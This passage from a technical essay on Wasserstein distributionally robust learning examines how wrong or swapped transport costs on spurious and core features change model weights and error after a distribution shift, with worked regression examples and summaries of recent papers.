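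Accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell only in line with ordinary accuracy. It fell further on photographs of household objects in unusual settings, though these also differ in viewpoint and rotation. This pattern fits Moayeri and colleagues' explanation that small perturbations can corrupt core features but be too small to disrupt spurious ones. The experiments concern small changes to pixels, so they don't show what an isotropic cost would do if the changes could replace a whole background.

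### Swapping the two costs

A chosen cost can do more damage than an isotropic one if it protects the wrong feature. Return to the original example, with $Y=S+\varepsilon$ and $V=Y+\eta$, and suppose somebody gives $V$ an infinite cost and $S$ a cost of 1. Regressing $Y$ on $V$ alone gives a coefficient of 2/3 and a residual $R$ with variance 2/3. The covariance of $S$ with this residual is 1/3. By the same rule as before, the learner drops $S$ once

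$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{(1/3)^2}{2/3}=\frac16.$$

This leaves a weight of 2/3 on the score. The training error is 0.67. After the clinic reverses its scoring, the error rises to 6.00, compared with 3.50 for ERM. The table gives results at $\delta=1$ for costs between the right and the swapped ones.

| Cost of changing $S$ / $V$ | Weight on $S$ | Weight on $V$ | Training error | Error after reversal |
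|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ / 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 / 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.07 |
| 1 / 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 3.25 |
| 1 / 10 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 4.93 |
| 1 / 100 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 5.64 |
| 1 / ∞ | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6.00 |

Training error does not reveal the mistake, since it is lower under the swapped infinite cost than under the correct infinite cost. The swapped cost also harms the model at a smaller radius. At $\delta=1/6$ it has already removed $S$, whereas the correct cost has only reduced the weight on $V$ from 0.50 to 0.35, which lowers the error after a reversal from 3.50 to 2.43.

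If a reversal is certain and the radius is 1, choosing a cost beats ERM on average when the modeler is more than 50% likely to have the features the right way round. The required confidence rises to 70% at a radius of 1/6, and it also rises if a reversal is less likely. With a 25% chance of a reversal and a radius of 1, the expected error is 1.25 for ERM, 2.00 for the swapped cost and 1.00 for the correct cost, so the modeler needs to be more than 75% sure. If the chance of a reversal is below one in six, ERM has the lower expected error even if the modeler is certain about the features. This may partly explain why the models with all features did so well in Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

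A few labelled cases from the target population can show which cost to choose. Kostin and colleagues study a learner with plenty of training data, a list of candidate feature sets and a small labelled sample from the target. Each large-radius feature-restricted cost corresponds to one candidate set. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in target error between the best candidate and the next best. They prove that, for a list of a given length, a number of labelled target cases proportional to $1/\Delta$ is enough to exploit the best candidate, and that no algorithm can reliably do so with fewer. The first result also requires enough training data and a limited change in the distribution of the features.

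After a full reversal, the model that uses only $S$ has an error of 1 and ERM has an error of 3.50, a difference of 2.50. If the relation only weakens, to $V=0.5Y+\eta$, ERM is better by 0.125, with an error of 0.875. Telling the two models apart then takes about 20 times as many patients. With simple cross-validation, the number needed can be proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error, which would mean 400 times as many. But choosing the wrong model adds less error in the second case.

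### Costs that are wrong by a factor

Most mistakes will be smaller than a complete swap. Suppose the assumed cost of any change is at most $k$ times the true cost. The assumed cost of any transport plan is then at most $k$ times its true cost, so a set with radius $k\delta$ contains every shift within a true distance of $\delta$. If a feature's cost is set too low, the set still contains these shifts, but the feature is penalized more than necessary. If a feature that does shift is given an infinite cost, no radius is large enough for the set to include that shift.

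Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, test errors of a moderate size. They ask the user for the probability $\rho_j$ that feature $j$ will shift by no more than $u_j$, and set its cost per unit to

$$\gamma_j=\frac{-\log(1-\rho_j)}{u_j}.$$

With $u_j=1$, a feature has a cost of 2.30 if it stays within its interval with probability 0.9, and 0.92 if that probability is 0.6. Categorical features have similar weights, and labels cannot change.

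On 13 public datasets, Sun and colleagues created 5,000 perturbed test sets for each setting, using perturbations drawn from the distributions on which the costs were based. Their method raised the average area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by up to 18% over an earlier robust method that weights all features equally, and raised the worst value by up to 48%. They chose the equal-weight method's radius by cross-validation on unshifted data, so some of the gain may come from the radius rather than the weights.

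They then put errors into the probabilities, either by lowering all of them by 0.1 or 0.2, raising all of them by 0.1, or drawing new ones within 0.2 of the originals. They report that performance stayed strong. But changing all the probabilities by the same amount barely changes the relative costs. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 from both probabilities changes the ratio of the costs from 2.5 to 2.4. The random errors are a better test, but still far from a swap. The perturbations are also independent of the label and symmetric around zero, so they weaken a feature's relation to the target without reversing it.

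A much more pessimistic result comes from *strategic classification*, where people change their own features to get a favorable decision. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in the estimated cost can reduce accuracy to a trivial level in the worst case.

For example, suppose half of a lender's applicants are qualified and have a score of 0.1, while the others have a score of 0. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and the lender believes that raising a score costs 1 per unit, so it expects nobody to raise theirs by more than 1. A threshold of 1.05 would then accept exactly the qualified applicants. If the true cost is 0.95 per unit, applicants will raise their scores by up to 1.053, so all of them pass and accuracy falls to 50%.

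This sudden failure does not occur in the worst-case error of linear regression with finite costs. If all the costs are 5% too high, correcting them raises the dual penalty by only about 2.5%. The failure matters more where people react to the model, as the insurance customers did by choosing another car color. There the cost describes people's behavior, and a small change in it can greatly change the model's decisions.

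Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy, minimizing the worst-case loss over a set of plausible costs, helps in both settings. In linear regression, if a modeler knows only a range for each feature's cost, the worst case uses the lowest value in every range. A modeler who can't tell whether $S$ or $V$ is spurious can guard against both feature-restricted sets at once, which gives the penalty $\sqrt\delta\,\max(|a|,|b|)$. At $\delta=1$ both weights are 0.37, and the error after a reversal is 3.02. This is half the error of the swapped cost and slightly lower than ERM's, but three times the error of the correct cost.

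### Group labels and shifts outside the set

Group labels can reduce how much the transport cost needs to encode about which features may shift. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) combines Group DRO with transport. At the upper level, the adversary may choose any mixture of the groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background. At the lower level, it may also move every data point within group $g$ by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training points in the group, but it cannot change labels. A group of 56 images, such as the waterbirds on land, therefore has ten times the radius of a group of 5,600.

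The group labels identify the spurious attribute, so making the background uninformative requires no transport. The transport radius can stay small and cover differences within a group, such as those between the few training images of waterbirds on land and those in the test set. Jo and colleagues report strong performance when the rare groups differ between training and testing, where existing methods failed. The design still needs some training images in every group. Because the radius depends on sample size, a large group gets little protection even if its images change substantially.

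The cost inside each group is the distance between the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, with equal weight on every direction, so the bird's features get no special protection. Because this distance depends on the network being trained, training can weaken the penalty by enlarging these outputs and shrinking the last layer's weights, unless something else fixes the scale.

What happens when the set misses the actual shift is the subject of Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. For a target distribution $P_T$, they bound the extra error of a Wasserstein robust model by

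$$L\cdot\inf_{Q:\,D(P_S,Q)\le\delta}D(Q,P_T)+C(\delta)+\text{terms that do not depend on }\delta,$$

where $P_S$ is the source distribution, $D$ is a Wasserstein distance with an unsquared cost, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the data move. The first term shrinks as the set gets closer to the target. The second, the price of regularization, grows with the radius. A larger set in the wrong direction therefore adds to the second term without reducing the first by much.

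The bound can be far too loose for a well-chosen cost. It multiplies the remaining distance by the same $L$ even when the model no longer uses the feature that shifts, as in the toxin example.

Li and colleagues compare this approach with *robust satisficing*, which replaces the radius with a tolerated loss $\tau$. The learner looks for the model whose loss exceeds $\tau$ by the smallest multiple of the distance the data have moved. Li and colleagues find that setting a radius works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Satisficing can work better when the direction is known and the assumed size is much too small.

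With satisficing, the learner in the toxin example no longer has to guess a radius but still has to choose the right cost. With an infinite cost on $S$, a tolerance of 1 is enough to select the model without $V$, and that model's loss never rises above 1 however far the score moves. With the costs swapped, a tolerance of 0.67 is enough to select the model that uses only the score. So a learner who gradually raises the tolerance until the multiple reaches zero would stop sooner with the wrong cost.
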